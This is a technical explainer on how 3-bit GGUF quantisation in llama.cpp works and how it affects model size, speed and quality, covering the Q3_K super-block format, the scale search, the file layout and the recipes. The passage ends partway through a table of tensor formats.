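# How 3-bit GGUF quantisation in llama.cpp changes a language model's quality and behaviour

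## What weight quantisation is, and what GGUF and llama.cpp do

Weight quantisation compresses a neural network by replacing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, with small integers that take fewer bits to store. People who run language models on their own computers depend on it, because many models as released do not fit in the memory of a laptop or a home graphics card. They usually run the compressed models with llama.cpp, an open-source program that many other applications also use to run models. It reads GGUF files, the usual format for these models, which range from about 8 bits per weight down to about 2. The 3-bit formats are near the low end, where the damage from rounding the weights becomes easy to measure.

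### Weights, tokens and training

A weight, or parameter, is a number by which a network multiplies one of its inputs. *Quantization from the ground up* (Rose, 2026) gives the example of an input of 2.0 multiplied by a weight of 0.5, for an output of 1.0. Where several connections meet, the network adds their products, and the results of one layer become the inputs of the next. A language model has billions of weights, which make up nearly all of its file. Developers arrange them in tensors, rectangular arrays that each belong to one part of the network.

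A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are typically short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position, it estimates the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Rounding the weights shifts the probabilities slightly. The most probable token often stays the same, but if two candidates were almost equally probable, a small shift can reverse their order, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

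Training usually has two stages. In the first, developers adjust the weights over a very large body of text until the model predicts the next token well. A model at this stage only continues text, and may answer a question with more questions. In the second stage, called instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies, and often on human judgements of which of two replies is better, so that it follows requests and declines harmful ones. Both stages adjust the same weights, so quantisation acts on the model's knowledge, skills and refusals together.

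### Why the number of bits matters

Most developers release their models with 16 bits per weight. That release is the full-precision original, the baseline for judging any compressed copy. Its size follows from a multiplication:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes (GB) at 16 bits per weight, 8 GB at 8 bits, 4 GB at 4 bits and 3 GB at 3 bits. A graphics card with 8 GB of memory cannot hold the 16-bit version. The 8-bit version would fill the card, leaving no memory for the text the software is working on, but the 4-bit and 3-bit versions fit easily. Rose gives the example of a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, which has 80 billion parameters and takes up 159.4 GB, more memory than almost any home computer has.

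### Rounding with a shared scale factor

The simplest way to quantise a tensor is to cut it into blocks of neighbouring weights and give each block one scale factor, which sets the distance between the values the block can represent. Each weight then becomes the integer nearest to its value divided by the scale factor:

q = round(w ÷ d)

ŵ = d × q

Here w is the original weight, d the scale factor, q the stored integer and ŵ the approximate weight that the program recovers when it runs the model. Three bits can represent eight integers, for instance −4 to 3. Take a block of four weights, 0.30, −0.12, 0.04 and −0.38, with a scale factor of 0.1. Dividing by the scale factor gives 3, −1.2, 0.4 and −3.8, which round to 3, −1, 0 and −4, so the program recovers 0.30, −0.10, 0.00 and −0.40. Four bits can represent sixteen integers, so the scale factor can shrink to 0.05 and still cover the same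 range. The recovered weights are then 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and −0.40, and the third weight is no longer rounded to zero. Each bit removed roughly doubles the scale factor, and therefore the largest possible rounding error, which is half the scale factor.

One large weight can make the other weights in its block much less accurate. If the fourth weight in the example were −2.0, the 3-bit scale factor would have to rise to 0.5, and the other three weights would come back as 0.50, 0 and 0. Smaller blocks limit the damage because each outlier affects fewer weights, but they need more scale factors, which take up space. Q8_0, the plain 8-bit format in llama.cpp, stores 32 weights as 8-bit integers with one 16-bit scale factor, which comes to 8 + 16/32 = 8.5 bits per weight. The later K-quants save space by quantising the scale factors too, and the 3-bit version, Q3_K, needs about 3.5 bits per weight.

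Bits per weight is the size of the stored weights in bits, including scale factors, divided by the number of weights. It is usually higher than a format's name suggests. The table gives file sizes for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024 and which has slightly more than 8 billion weights.

| Format | Nominal bits | Size of 8 billion weights at the nominal bits | Actual file size | Actual bits per weight |
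|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (original) | 16 | 16 GB | 16.07 GB | 16.0 |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 8 GB | 8.54 GB | 8.5 |
| Q4_K | 4 | 4 GB | 4.92 GB | 4.9 |
| Q3_K | 3 | 3 GB | 4.02 GB | 4.0 |

A "3-bit" file of this model thus uses about four bits per weight, partly because it stores scale factors and partly because its recipe keeps some tensors at higher precision than others. The gap between nominal and actual bits per weight is proportionally larger for the smallest formats. Debian's copy of the llama.cpp documentation lists Llama-3.1-8B at 2.0042 bits per weight in IQ1_S, the smallest format and nominally 1-bit, and at 2.9294 in IQ2_M, nominally 2-bit. One "low-bit" file can therefore be nearly 50% larger than another, and the quality loss measured on one is a poor guide to the loss in the other.

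Going from 4 to 3 bits saves about 0.9 GB for a model of this size. For the 80-billion-parameter model in Rose's example, the same bits per weight would give files of roughly 49 GB and 40 GB, and a machine with 48 GB of memory could load only the 3-bit one. Users usually go down to 3 bits because they want a particular model, or the largest one possible, and the 4-bit copy does not quite fit.

### Quantising after training, or training with quantisation in view

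Everything described so far is post-training quantisation, which means rounding the weights of a finished model and saving the result. It needs no training run and often only modest hardware, so volunteers and small companies can quantise models they didn't make. However, the model has not been trained to work with the rounded weights.

In quantisation-aware training, the developer simulates rounding while the model is still being trained. The network makes its predictions with rounded weights, and the training procedure adjusts the underlying precise weights to reduce the errors. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the errors give no indication of which way to adjust it. A common remedy is to ignore the rounding step when calculating the adjustments, but keep it when making predictions. Training can then find weights that still work after rounding. This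 takes more training, with suitable data and far more computing power than rounding alone, so most GGUF files are made by quantising a model after training.

### Perplexity

The most common single number for the damage is perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of N tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token, having seen the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all N tokens. Lower is better. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

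Suppose a text has three tokens and the full-precision model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −0.693, −1.386 and −2.303, which average −1.461. The model's perplexity is the exponential of 1.461, or 4.31, so on average it was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 4.31 equally likely tokens. If a quantised copy gives the same tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.08, its perplexity is 5, which is 16% higher.

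Perplexity depends on the text and on how the model's tokeniser divides it, so it is most useful for comparing copies of one model on the same text. Because it is an average, changes in opposite directions can cancel. A copy that gave the three tokens 0.25, 0.5 and 0.1 would still score 4.31, although two of its three predictions had changed a lot. The formula also leaves out the probabilities of tokens that did not occur in the text. Another measure, KL divergence, includes them by comparing all the probabilities of the two models.

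### From a MacBook experiment to version 1.0.0

Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023, just after Meta released its language model LLaMA. The program performs inference, meaning it runs a model that has already been trained. It is built on ggml, a tensor arithmetic library that Gerganov had begun the previous September. Meta's own code for LLaMA required Nvidia hardware. *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original description of llama.cpp, which Gerganov had "hacked in an evening" with the goal "to run the model using 4-bit quantization on a MacBook". Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a laptop that same month, and the 13-billion version the next morning. Quantisation was part of llama.cpp from the start, and the program has since gained support for graphics cards from several makers as well as for ordinary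 processors.

A single GGUF file holds everything a program needs to load a model, including the weights, the vocabulary of tokens and a description of the architecture. The UK National Archives date the format to August 2023 in *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in PRONOM, their registry of file formats. According to the GGUF specification, it succeeded three earlier formats, GGML, GGMF and GGJT. These stored a model's settings as a list of values without labels, so adding a new kind of setting could make existing files unreadable. The key difference between GGUF and GGJT, the last of the three, is that GGUF gives every setting a name.

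On 20 February 2026 Gerganov's team, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, whose website is the main place to publish open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download). Willison was optimistic about the move because Hugging Face already maintained Transformers, the software library behind most model releases, and the two groups planned to make the projects work together more closely. On 3 September Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, and promised that the platform would stay open to every maker of models and hardware.

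Until late 2026, llama.cpp identified its releases by a running build count, which had reached the thousands. Version 1.0.0, announced on 13 November 2026, ended that practice (ggml-org, *llama.cpp v1.0.0*, 2026). *Local AI Weekly #11* (Prakash, 2026) reports that the release removed 36 outdated functions from the programming interface. The release also added an 8-bit format for the memory that a model uses during a long conversation. This format compresses temporary data and is separate from weight quantisation, but a user can combine the two.

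### How many people run these files, and what they are running

Nobody knows exactly how many people use GGUF models, because anyone can copy a file and run it offline, but the available figures indicate a large number. Ollama (2026), whose application downloads and runs open models, reported in July that it served 8.9 million developers, though some may use only its paid cloud service. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) reports more than 200,000 GGUF builds (each a quantised file or set of files) on Hugging Face, and over 81 million downloads of a single model family, Llama-3.2, in Ollama's library. The number of people is far lower than the number of downloads, because one person or automated system can download a model many times. The llama.cpp website shows about 123,500 stars on the code-hosting service GitHub, where users star projects they like or want to follow,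 but most people who run llama.cpp through another application would have no reason to visit its GitHub page.

These counts do not separate 3-bit files from the rest, and 4-bit files are probably much more common. Singh and colleagues note that Ollama's standard download command fetches Q4_K_M, a medium-sized 4-bit version, for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. A user who types only the model's name therefore gets a quantised copy without asking for one. People more often choose a 3-bit copy deliberately, to fit a larger model into the same memory.

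The copy people run is seldom the model whose test results the developer published. Developers report those results in a model card, a document released with the model, but Singh and colleagues know of no standard model card that also gives quantised copies' scores on the same tests. Rose estimates that quantisation typically makes a model four times smaller and twice as fast, with a 5–10% loss in accuracy. That reduction in size corresponds to going from 16 bits per weight to 4, so the estimate cannot be assumed to hold at 3 bits, where the rounding steps are about twice as wide.

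Two files of the same model with the same format label may hold different numbers, because the people who make builds choose different quantisation recipes. Singh and colleagues compared 27 sets of builds, 13 from Ollama and 14 from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models. They tested each set at several levels of compression, down to 2 bits. Builds of the same model from the two providers gave different results, and the researchers concluded that each build needs its own test.

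## From a trained model to a running GGUF file

Meta published the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Hugging Face as a folder containing four files of 16-bit weights, a configuration file with the network's dimensions, and files that define the tokeniser. To run a 3-bit copy in llama.cpp, someone must convert this folder to a single 16-bit GGUF file and then quantise that file. Most users download a 3-bit file that someone else has already made this way.

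### Converting the released model

The package managers Homebrew and Winget install the compiled programs, as the llama.cpp website notes. The conversion script is in the project's source code. For a user who has accepted Meta's licence, the commands are:

```
hf download meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct --local-dir Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct
python3 convert_hf_to_gguf.py ./Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct --outfile llama-bf16.gguf --outtype bf16
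```

The script reads the name of the model's architecture from the configuration file and looks up the matching converter in a registry. A model with a new design may have to wait until a contributor adds a converter, although Hugging Face's *llama.cpp*, a page of its Transformers documentation, states that the script converts any Transformers model. The converter renames the tensors, according to Hugging Face, so that `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` becomes `blk.0.attn_q.weight` in the GGUF file. It also rearranges some tensors into the order that llama.cpp expects and adds the vocabulary.

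Meta released the weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format, and the command above keeps that format. Conversion therefore does not round the weights, so the 16-bit GGUF file can be used as the full-precision original in later comparisons.

### Quantising the 16-bit file

```
llama-quantize llama-bf16.gguf llama-Q3_K_M.gguf Q3_K_M 8
```

`llama-quantize` takes as arguments the input file, the output file, the recipe and the number of processor threads. For each tensor, it looks up the format the recipe prescribes, rounds the weights block by block and writes the result. It leaves very small tensors at higher precision because rounding them would save almost no space. The program never runs the model, so it needs no graphics card, and quantising a model of this size typically takes minutes.

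Several options change the recipe. `--pure` turns off the mixture of formats, though the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models recommends mixing because a good mixture greatly reduces the error for a slight increase in bits per weight. `--output-tensor-type` and `--token-embedding-type` set the formats of two large tensors at the ends of the network. `--imatrix` supplies an importance matrix, which contains statistics of the model's activations on sample text and is used to reduce rounding error in the weights that matter more. The guide in Debian marks this option "highly recommended".

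The input should be the 16-bit file, even if a 4-bit or 8-bit copy is already on the disk. Quantising one of those copies rounds the weights a second time, and the errors can add up. The program only accepts such input if the user adds `--allow-requantize`, which can "severely reduce quality", according to Debian's *llama-quantize* manual page.

### The file, from first byte to last

A GGUF file begins with a 24-byte header, followed by the metadata, the tensor descriptions and the weights. The table lists these parts in order, with their contents in a typical 3-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B.

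| Part | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Magic number | 4 bytes | 47 47 55 46 in hexadecimal, the letters "GGUF" |
| Version | 4 bytes | 3 |
| Number of tensors | 8 bytes | 292 |
| Number of metadata entries | 8 bytes | A few dozen |
| Metadata | Several megabytes | Model settings, tokeniser, chat template |
| Tensor descriptions | A few kilobytes per hundred tensors | Name, shape, type and offset of each tensor |
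| Padding | At most 31 bytes | Filler up to the next multiple of 32 |
| Tensor data | About 4 GB | The packed weights |

The magic number identifies the file type, whatever the file's name. Version 3 of the format added support for processors that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order.

Each metadata entry has a name, a type code and a value. Course notes from the University of Freiburg list 13 types, including integers of several sizes, text strings and arrays. In the Llama file, `general.architecture` is `llama`, `llama.block_count` is 32 (the number of layers) and `general.file_type` is 12, the code for Q3_K_M. A program can skip an entry it does not recognise, because the type code and any stored length show where the next entry begins.

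The tensor descriptions list each tensor's name, shape, type and offset, which is its starting position counted from the beginning of the tensor data. For example, `blk.0.attn_q.weight`, a matrix in the first layer, has a shape of 4,096 by 4,096 and type 11, which stands for Q3_K. That format packs 256 weights into 110 bytes, so the matrix takes up 7,208,960 bytes, compared with 33,554,432 in the 16-bit file. Every tensor has its own type, so one file can mix several formats, and the "Q3_K_M" in a file's name refers only to the recipe for that mix.

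### Why the tokeniser and chat template are in the file

A model receives text as token numbers, and the numbering is fixed during training. If a program used another model's vocabulary, the same sentence would turn into different numbers and the model would produce nonsense. The metadata lists all 128,256 of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens and the rules for splitting text into them.

The chat template is a short script that turns a conversation into a single text. During instruction tuning, developers put special markers around each message to show where it begins and ends and whether it comes from the user or the model. Each model family has its own markers, and a model may answer badly or fail to stop if they are missing. A GGUF file can store the template alongside the tokeniser, which lets a program prepare the input correctly from a single download, but the template is optional and some files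 lack one.

### Loading the file

The main programs in llama.cpp now run as subcommands of a single command, `llama`. The README in ggml-org's *llama.cpp* uses `llama cli` to chat in the terminal and `llama serve` to run a local server, which includes a web page for chatting and accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. Older guides use the names `llama-cli` and `llama-server`.

```
llama cli -m llama-Q3_K_M.gguf
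llama serve -m llama-Q3_K_M.gguf
llama cli -hf bartowski/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-GGUF:Q3_K_M
```

The last command downloads a finished build from Hugging Face. The suffix after the colon selects the quantisation. It is optional, according to the manual in Debian, but without it the command usually defaults to Q4_K_M rather than a 3-bit file.

By default, llama.cpp loads the file by memory mapping. The operating system assigns the file a range of memory addresses and reads each part from the disk when the program first uses it. The program can then use the weights without making a second copy. If the user soon restarts the program, much of the file may still be in memory, so loading is faster. A model larger than the available memory can also run, though very slowly, because the system has to keep reading weights from the disk. GGUF documentation on Mintlify explains that the format aligns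 tensors so that programs can map them directly, which is the purpose of the padding. Any layers that run on a separate graphics card still have to be copied to its memory.

### Multiplying packed weights

To process a token, each layer multiplies its weight matrices by activations, the numbers that come from the previous layer. Unpacking all the weights to 16 bits beforehand would undo the saving in memory. On an ordinary processor, llama.cpp instead rounds the activations to 8-bit integers in blocks, each with its own scale factor, and multiplies integers by integers. For one block,

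Σ wᵢxᵢ ≈ d × e × Σ qᵢpᵢ

where w and x are the original weights and activations, q and p the corresponding integers, and d and e their scale factors. The program adds up the results of all the blocks in a row of the matrix, then discards the 8-bit activations.

The block of four weights from the earlier example is stored as 3, −1, 0 and −4 with a scale factor of 0.1. If the activations are 0.503, −0.248, 1.27 and 0.806, they round to 50, −25, 127 and 81 with a scale factor of 0.01. The sum of the integer products is −149, and multiplying by both scale factors gives −0.149. With exact activations, the rounded weights would give −0.147 and the original weights −0.075, so almost all of the error in this example comes from the 3-bit weights. In a real row of thousands of weights, many of the errors partly cancel.

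The method varies with the hardware. On Nvidia cards llama.cpp also commonly uses 8-bit activations, but on Apple's graphics processors it unpacks a few weights at a time and multiplies them by floating-point activations. The method can also depend on how many tokens are processed at once. Hugging Face's *GGUF kernels*, a package of routines taken from ggml, multiplies packed weights directly when there are only a few rows of activations. For larger batches, its documentation advises unpacking the matrix and using ordinary multiplication, since the matrix is then unpacked once for many tokens.

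### Reading a prompt and writing a reply

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read data from memory, usually limits generation speed. The model generates one token at a time, and the processor must read nearly all the weights for each one. A laptop that reads 100 GB per second could generate at most about 6 tokens per second with the 16-bit Llama file (16.07 GB), 20 with the 4-bit file (4.92 GB) and 25 with the 3-bit file (4.02 GB). Real speeds are lower, partly because unpacking the quantised weights takes time.

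Unlike a reply's tokens, a prompt's tokens are all known in advance, so llama.cpp can process them together, by default up to 512 at a time. It then uses each weight it reads for up to 512 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model requires about 16 billion additions and multiplications per token, or 8.2 trillion for a full batch. If the same laptop can do 2 trillion per second, the arithmetic takes about four seconds, while reading the 3-bit weights takes 0.04 seconds. Smaller weights therefore speed up writing replies much more than reading long prompts.

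Developers measure prompt-reading speed and generation speed separately. The dashboard that angt presented in November in *Introducing the llama.cpp benchmark dashboard for AMD Ryzen and Radeon* (2026) does this for AMD hardware. In an April test of a Qwen model, Willison recorded 54 tokens per second for reading the prompt and 26 for generation. The prompt had only 20 tokens, too few to show the full advantage of processing them together.

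### Splitting a model between the graphics card and main memory

Graphics cards usually have much faster memory than the rest of the computer, but less of it. If a model does not fit, llama.cpp can put some layers on the card and leave the others in main memory, where the ordinary processor runs them. Recent versions choose the split automatically, and the user can set the number of layers on the card with `-ngl`:

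```
llama cli -m llama-Q3_K_M.gguf -ngl 24
```

Only the activations pass between the two parts, and they are small, but reading from the slower memory can still take most of the time. Suppose a card has just enough free memory for the 3-bit Llama file and can be read at 400 GB per second, while main memory can be read at 50 GB per second. The 3-bit model takes about 10 milliseconds per token, so it can generate at most 100 tokens per second. With the 4-bit model, 0.9 GB has to stay in main memory, which adds 18 milliseconds per token and lowers the maximum to about 36 tokens per second. Going from 4 to 3 bits nearly triples the maximum speed here, although the file is only 18% smaller.

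Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so they slow down less when split between the graphics card and main memory. Qwen3-Coder-Next, for example, has 80 billion weights but uses about 3 billion per token. The `--n-cpu-moe` option keeps the expert weights of a chosen number of layers in main memory, while the card processes the parts of the model that every token needs.

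### The key-value cache

The key-value cache takes up memory in addition to the weights. In each layer, the attention mechanism compares the current token with all earlier ones, using two sets of numbers for each token, its keys and values. The program stores these in the cache so that it does not have to recalculate them for every new token.

Llama-3.1-8B stores 65,536 such numbers per token (32 layers × 8 attention groups × 128 numbers × 2, for keys and values). At 16 bits each, that is 131,072 bytes. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, up to the model's limit of 131,072 tokens:

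| Tokens in the conversation | 16-bit cache | Q8_0 cache | Q4_0 cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.07 GB | 0.57 GB | 0.30 GB |
| 32,768 | 4.29 GB | 2.28 GB | 1.21 GB |
| 131,072 | 17.18 GB | 9.13 GB | 4.83 GB |

At 32,768 tokens, the 16-bit cache is larger than the 3-bit weights. It also slows generation, because the program has to read the cache as well as the weights for each new token. Users can shorten the maximum conversation with `-c`, or quantise the cache:

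```
llama serve -m llama-Q3_K_M.gguf -c 32768 -fa on --cache-type-k q8_0 --cache-type-v q8_0
```

The `-fa on` option turns on flash attention, a faster way of calculating attention, which llama.cpp requires for quantised values.

The user can choose the cache format each time the program starts, independently of the weight format. `llama-quantize` rounds the weights once and can take minutes to search for good scale factors, but the program has to round keys and values while the model is running. The program therefore uses simple cache formats with blocks of 32 numbers, without K-quants or an importance matrix. The rounding error in the cache also depends on the conversation, and a longer conversation contains more rounded entries. A test of weight quantisation should keep the cache at 16 bits so that cache quantisation doesn't also affect the results.

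### Other programs that run GGUF files

Many people use llama.cpp without typing any of these commands. Ollama, LM Studio and Jan all use its engine (Sun, 2026, *Transformers now runs llama.cpp quants*), as does Docker Model Runner (k33g_org, 2026, *llmman, the unified interface for language models*). The llmman tool, described in the same article, can download a model, run it through llama.cpp and make it available to programs written for OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Ollama's interface. Llamafile can combine llama.cpp and a model in one executable file. It passes the usual llama.cpp options to the engine (Mozilla.ai, *CLI Arguments and Flags*).

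Programs with their own GGUF reader may not support every format. If a reader does not support a tensor's type number, it cannot unpack that tensor's weights, even if it can read the rest of the file. vLLM is a program for serving models to many users. A user's post on its forum, *Gguf pypi release version 0.18.0 (27 feb)* (2026), reported that the official Python package for reading GGUF had not been updated since June 2025. The February release added type 39, a newer 4-bit format called MXFP4.

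Hugging Face's Transformers library has been able to open GGUF files since May 2024, but until recently it unpacked all the weights on loading. Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation describes this as a way to train a model further, with the weights expanded to 32 bits. The 4-bit build of Qwen3.5-4B, a 2.74 GB file, would then need about 17 GB of memory. On 22 September 2026, Hugging Face announced that Transformers could keep the weights packed and calculate with ggml's own routines:

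```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

repo = "unsloth/Qwen3.5-4B-GGUF"
file = "Qwen3.5-4B-Q4_K_M.gguf"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(repo, gguf_file=file)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(repo, gguf_file=file)
```

At launch, this worked only on Macs with Apple processors and for models with the Qwen3.5 architecture, according to Park (2026), in *Hugging Face Transformers, 이제 GGUF 가중치도 지원하여 바로 불러와 실행 가능*. Park reports that generation on a MacBook Pro with an M2 Max was nearly as fast as in llama.cpp. Researchers who already use Transformers can therefore test the same packed file that people run at home. The activations differ slightly from those in llama.cpp on a CPU, because Transformers keeps them at 32 bits.

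## How the Q3_K formats store a weight in about three and a half bits

Q4_0, one of the oldest formats in llama.cpp, is the simplest place to start. Like Q8_0, it stores one 16-bit scale factor for each block of 32 weights, but it stores each weight as a four-bit integer from −8 to 7. A block takes 18 bytes (2 for the scale factor and 16 for the integers), or 4.5 bits per weight.

The encoder (the part of `llama-quantize` that rounds the weights) sets the scale factor by dividing the weight furthest from zero by −8, so that weight is stored as exactly −8. If the weight is positive, the scale factor is negative, and the range extends further above zero than below it. *A Hardware-Aware, Per-Layer Methodology for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how signed scales help a format with unequal ends by effectively giving it two different sets of values to choose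 from in each block.

A 3-bit version of Q4_0 would need 3 + 16/32 = 3.5 bits per weight. Blocks of 16 would raise this to 4 bits, while blocks of 256 would lower it to 3.06 bits but make the rounding coarser. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the largest of 16 is typically about 2.1 standard deviations from zero and the largest of 256 about 3.0, so going from blocks of 16 to blocks of 256 would roughly double the average squared error.

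### The 110 bytes of a super-block

Q3_K has blocks of 16 weights and still uses less than 3.5 bits per weight, because it quantises the scale factors too. Sixteen blocks make up a super-block of 256 weights. Each block has a 6-bit integer scale, and one 16-bit scale factor per super-block multiplies all sixteen. The total is 3 + 6/16 + 16/256 = 3.4375 bits per weight.

*Llamas on the Web* (2026) notes that the developers never explicitly laid out the reasoning behind the K-quants, so the source code is the best description of them. That paper describes K-quants as having blocks of 32, which is true of the 4-bit and 5-bit versions. For Q3_K, llama.cpp's source code specifies sixteen blocks of 16, and so does *Designing Efficient LLM Accelerators for Edge Devices* (2024), which presents a custom chip design for multiplying Q3_K weights. The super-block has four parts, in this order:

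| Part | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| High bits | 32 | The third bit of each of the 256 integers |
| Low bits | 64 | The lower two bits of each integer |
| Block scales | 12 | Sixteen 6-bit integers |
| Overall scale factor | 2 | One 16-bit floating-point number |
| Total | 110 | 880 bits for 256 weights |

Three-bit integers do not fit evenly into 8-bit bytes, so the format splits each into two low bits and one high bit and stores the two parts separately. Each low-bit byte holds two bits from each of four weights, and each high-bit byte holds one bit from each of eight. The weights that share a byte are spaced 32 positions apart, so a processor can unpack 32 neighbouring weights with the same shift and mask.

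To decode a weight, the program calculates

ŵ = d × s × q

q = low bits + 4 × high bit − 4

s = stored scale − 32

where d is the overall scale factor. The integer q runs from −4 to 3, and s from −32 to 31. Suppose d is 0.0015 and a block's stored scale is 45. Then s is 13, and the step between neighbouring values in that block is 0.0015 × 13 = 0.0195. A weight with low bits 10 (2 in decimal) and a high bit of 0 has q = 2 + 0 − 4 = −2, so the program recovers −0.039.

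Q3_K has no offset, so zero is always one of the eight available values. Q4_K also stores a minimum for each block, which lets the range shift to fit a block whose weights are mostly positive or mostly negative.

llama.cpp packs the scales into 12 bytes, with the lower four bits of each scale in the first eight bytes and the upper two bits in the last four. This layout is easy to get wrong. oxillama-quant, a Rust library for reading GGUF formats, documents the same 110 bytes and the same formula, but its version 0.1.1 reads some scales whole from the lower six bits of a byte, so it would recover wrong weights from a real Q3_K file. Its tests would not catch this error because they use blocks packed in the library's own order.

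### Rounding eight weights at 3 and 4 bits

For example, eight weights from one block might be 0.031, −0.012, 0.054, −0.078, 0.007, 0.022, −0.040 and 0.015. The furthest from zero is −0.078, and dividing it by −4, the lowest 3-bit integer, gives a step of 0.0195. At 4 bits, the integers run from −8 to 7 and the step is half as large, 0.00975. The error is the original weight minus the recovered one.

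| Weight | 3-bit integer | Recovered | Error | 4-bit integer | Recovered | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 2 | 0.0390 | −0.0080 | 3 | 0.02925 | 0.00175 |
| −0.012 | −1 | −0.0195 | 0.0075 | −1 | −0.00975 | −0.00225 |
| 0.054 | 3 | 0.0585 | −0.0045 | 6 | 0.05850 | −0.00450 |
| −0.078 | −4 | −0.0780 | 0 | −8 | −0.07800 | 0 |
| 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0.0070 | 1 | 0.00975 | −0.00275 |
| 0.022 | 1 | 0.0195 | 0.0025 | 2 | 0.01950 | 0.00250 |
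| −0.040 | −2 | −0.0390 | −0.0010 | −4 | −0.03900 | −0.00100 |
| 0.015 | 1 | 0.0195 | −0.0045 | 2 | 0.01950 | −0.00450 |

The extra bit makes no difference to five of the eight weights, because the 4-bit values include all the 3-bit ones, which were already the nearest for those five. The other three weights are much more accurate at 4 bits. The weights 0.022 and 0.015 decode to the same number at both 3 and 4 bits, and 0.007 is rounded to zero at 3 bits. The mean squared error is 27.1 millionths at 3 bits and 7.9 millionths at 4 bits.

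### Why one bit less roughly quadruples the squared error

A general formula predicts these figures quite well. Let Δ be the step. Rounding to the nearest value leaves an error e between −Δ/2 and Δ/2. If every error in that interval is equally likely, the errors average zero, and their variance is the mean of e² over the interval:

Var(e) = (1/Δ) × ∫ e² de, from −Δ/2 to Δ/2

= (1/Δ) × (2/3) × (Δ/2)³

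= Δ²/12

*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) applies this standard approximation to the formats in llama.cpp. For the example, the approximation gives 31.7 millionths at 3 bits and 7.9 millionths at 4 bits, a ratio of about 4, because removing a bit doubles Δ and so quadruples Δ². The eight weights gave a ratio of 3.4, which is unsurprising for such a small sample. Kurt approximates the step as the full range divided by 2ᵇ − 1 for b bits, which raises the ratio between 3 and 4 bits to about 4.6.

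If the errors in the weights are independent, quadrupling the variance of each weight's error doubles the typical error in a layer's output. The formula applies only roughly to the comparison between Q3_K and Q4_K, because Q4_K uses blocks of 32 weights and has an offset.

The formula also holds only if no weight falls outside the range. Q3_K reaches four steps in one direction but only three in the other, so it clips some weights. If the example block also contained 0.076, that weight would be 3.9 steps from zero. The nearest available value is three steps, or 0.0585, which leaves an error of 0.0175, almost a whole step.

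### How the encoder searches for scales

Mapping the largest weight exactly to −4 is only a starting point, because a slightly different step may suit the rest of the block better. For fixed integers, the best step has an exact formula. The encoder gives each weight w an importance a and minimises the total weighted squared error, Σ a(w − Δq)². Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

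Δ = Σ awq ÷ Σ aq²

and the error that remains is

Σ aw² − (Σ awq)² ÷ Σ aq²

The first term is fixed, so the encoder looks for integers that make the second term as large as possible. By default a is w², which makes errors in large weights count more. The search for a super-block goes as follows:

1. In each block, the encoder divides the weight furthest from zero by −4 and rounds all 16 weights with that step.
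2. It goes through the weights one at a time, calculates the best step for the other 15 and rounds the weight again with it. If the integer changes and the total error falls, it keeps the new integer. It makes up to five passes and stops early if a pass changes nothing.
3. It takes the block step furthest from zero, divides it by −32 to get d, and rounds every block's step to a whole multiple of d. These multiples are the 6-bit scales.
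4. It rounds all 256 weights once more, with the steps that the decoder will actually use.

If the eight weights in the example were a complete block, the formula would give a step of 0.0191 instead of 0.0195. No integer would change, and the total squared error would fall by 11%. However, with d at 0.0015, the new step is 12.7 times d. The encoder rounds this to 13, which returns the step to 0.0195 and cancels the reduction in error.

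Rounding the scales causes the largest relative errors in blocks of small weights. The step can be off by at most about 1.6% in a block with a scale of 31, but by up to 12.5% in a block with a scale of 4. If a block's best step is less than half of d, its scale rounds to zero and all 16 weights are decoded as zero. The absolute errors are still small because these blocks contain the smallest weights in the super-block.

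When the user supplies an importance matrix, the encoder includes activation statistics in a and tries 19 starting steps per block. Even without one, the search takes little time. Kurt used a server with 96 processor cores to quantise Llama-3.1-8B, and each of the three 3-bit recipes took about half a minute.

### What the S, M and L recipes change

All three recipes use the same Q3_K format. They differ in which tensors they store in the larger K-quants Q4_K (4.5 bits per weight), Q5_K (5.5) or Q6_K (6.5625).

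Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has seven large matrices. Four belong to attention: `attn_q`, `attn_k` and `attn_v` produce the queries, keys and values, and `attn_output` combines the results. The other three form the feed-forward part, in which `ffn_gate` and `ffn_up` expand the activations to a greater width and `ffn_down` brings them back. The model also has a token embedding matrix at the start, which turns tokens into activations, and an output matrix at the end, which turns activations into a score for every token. llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp* contains the rules for ordinary models without experts:

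| Tensors | Share of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B | Q3_K_S | Q3_K_M | Q3_K_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings, `attn_q`, `attn_k`, `ffn_gate`, `ffn_up` | 61.7% | Q3_K | Q3_K | Q3_K |
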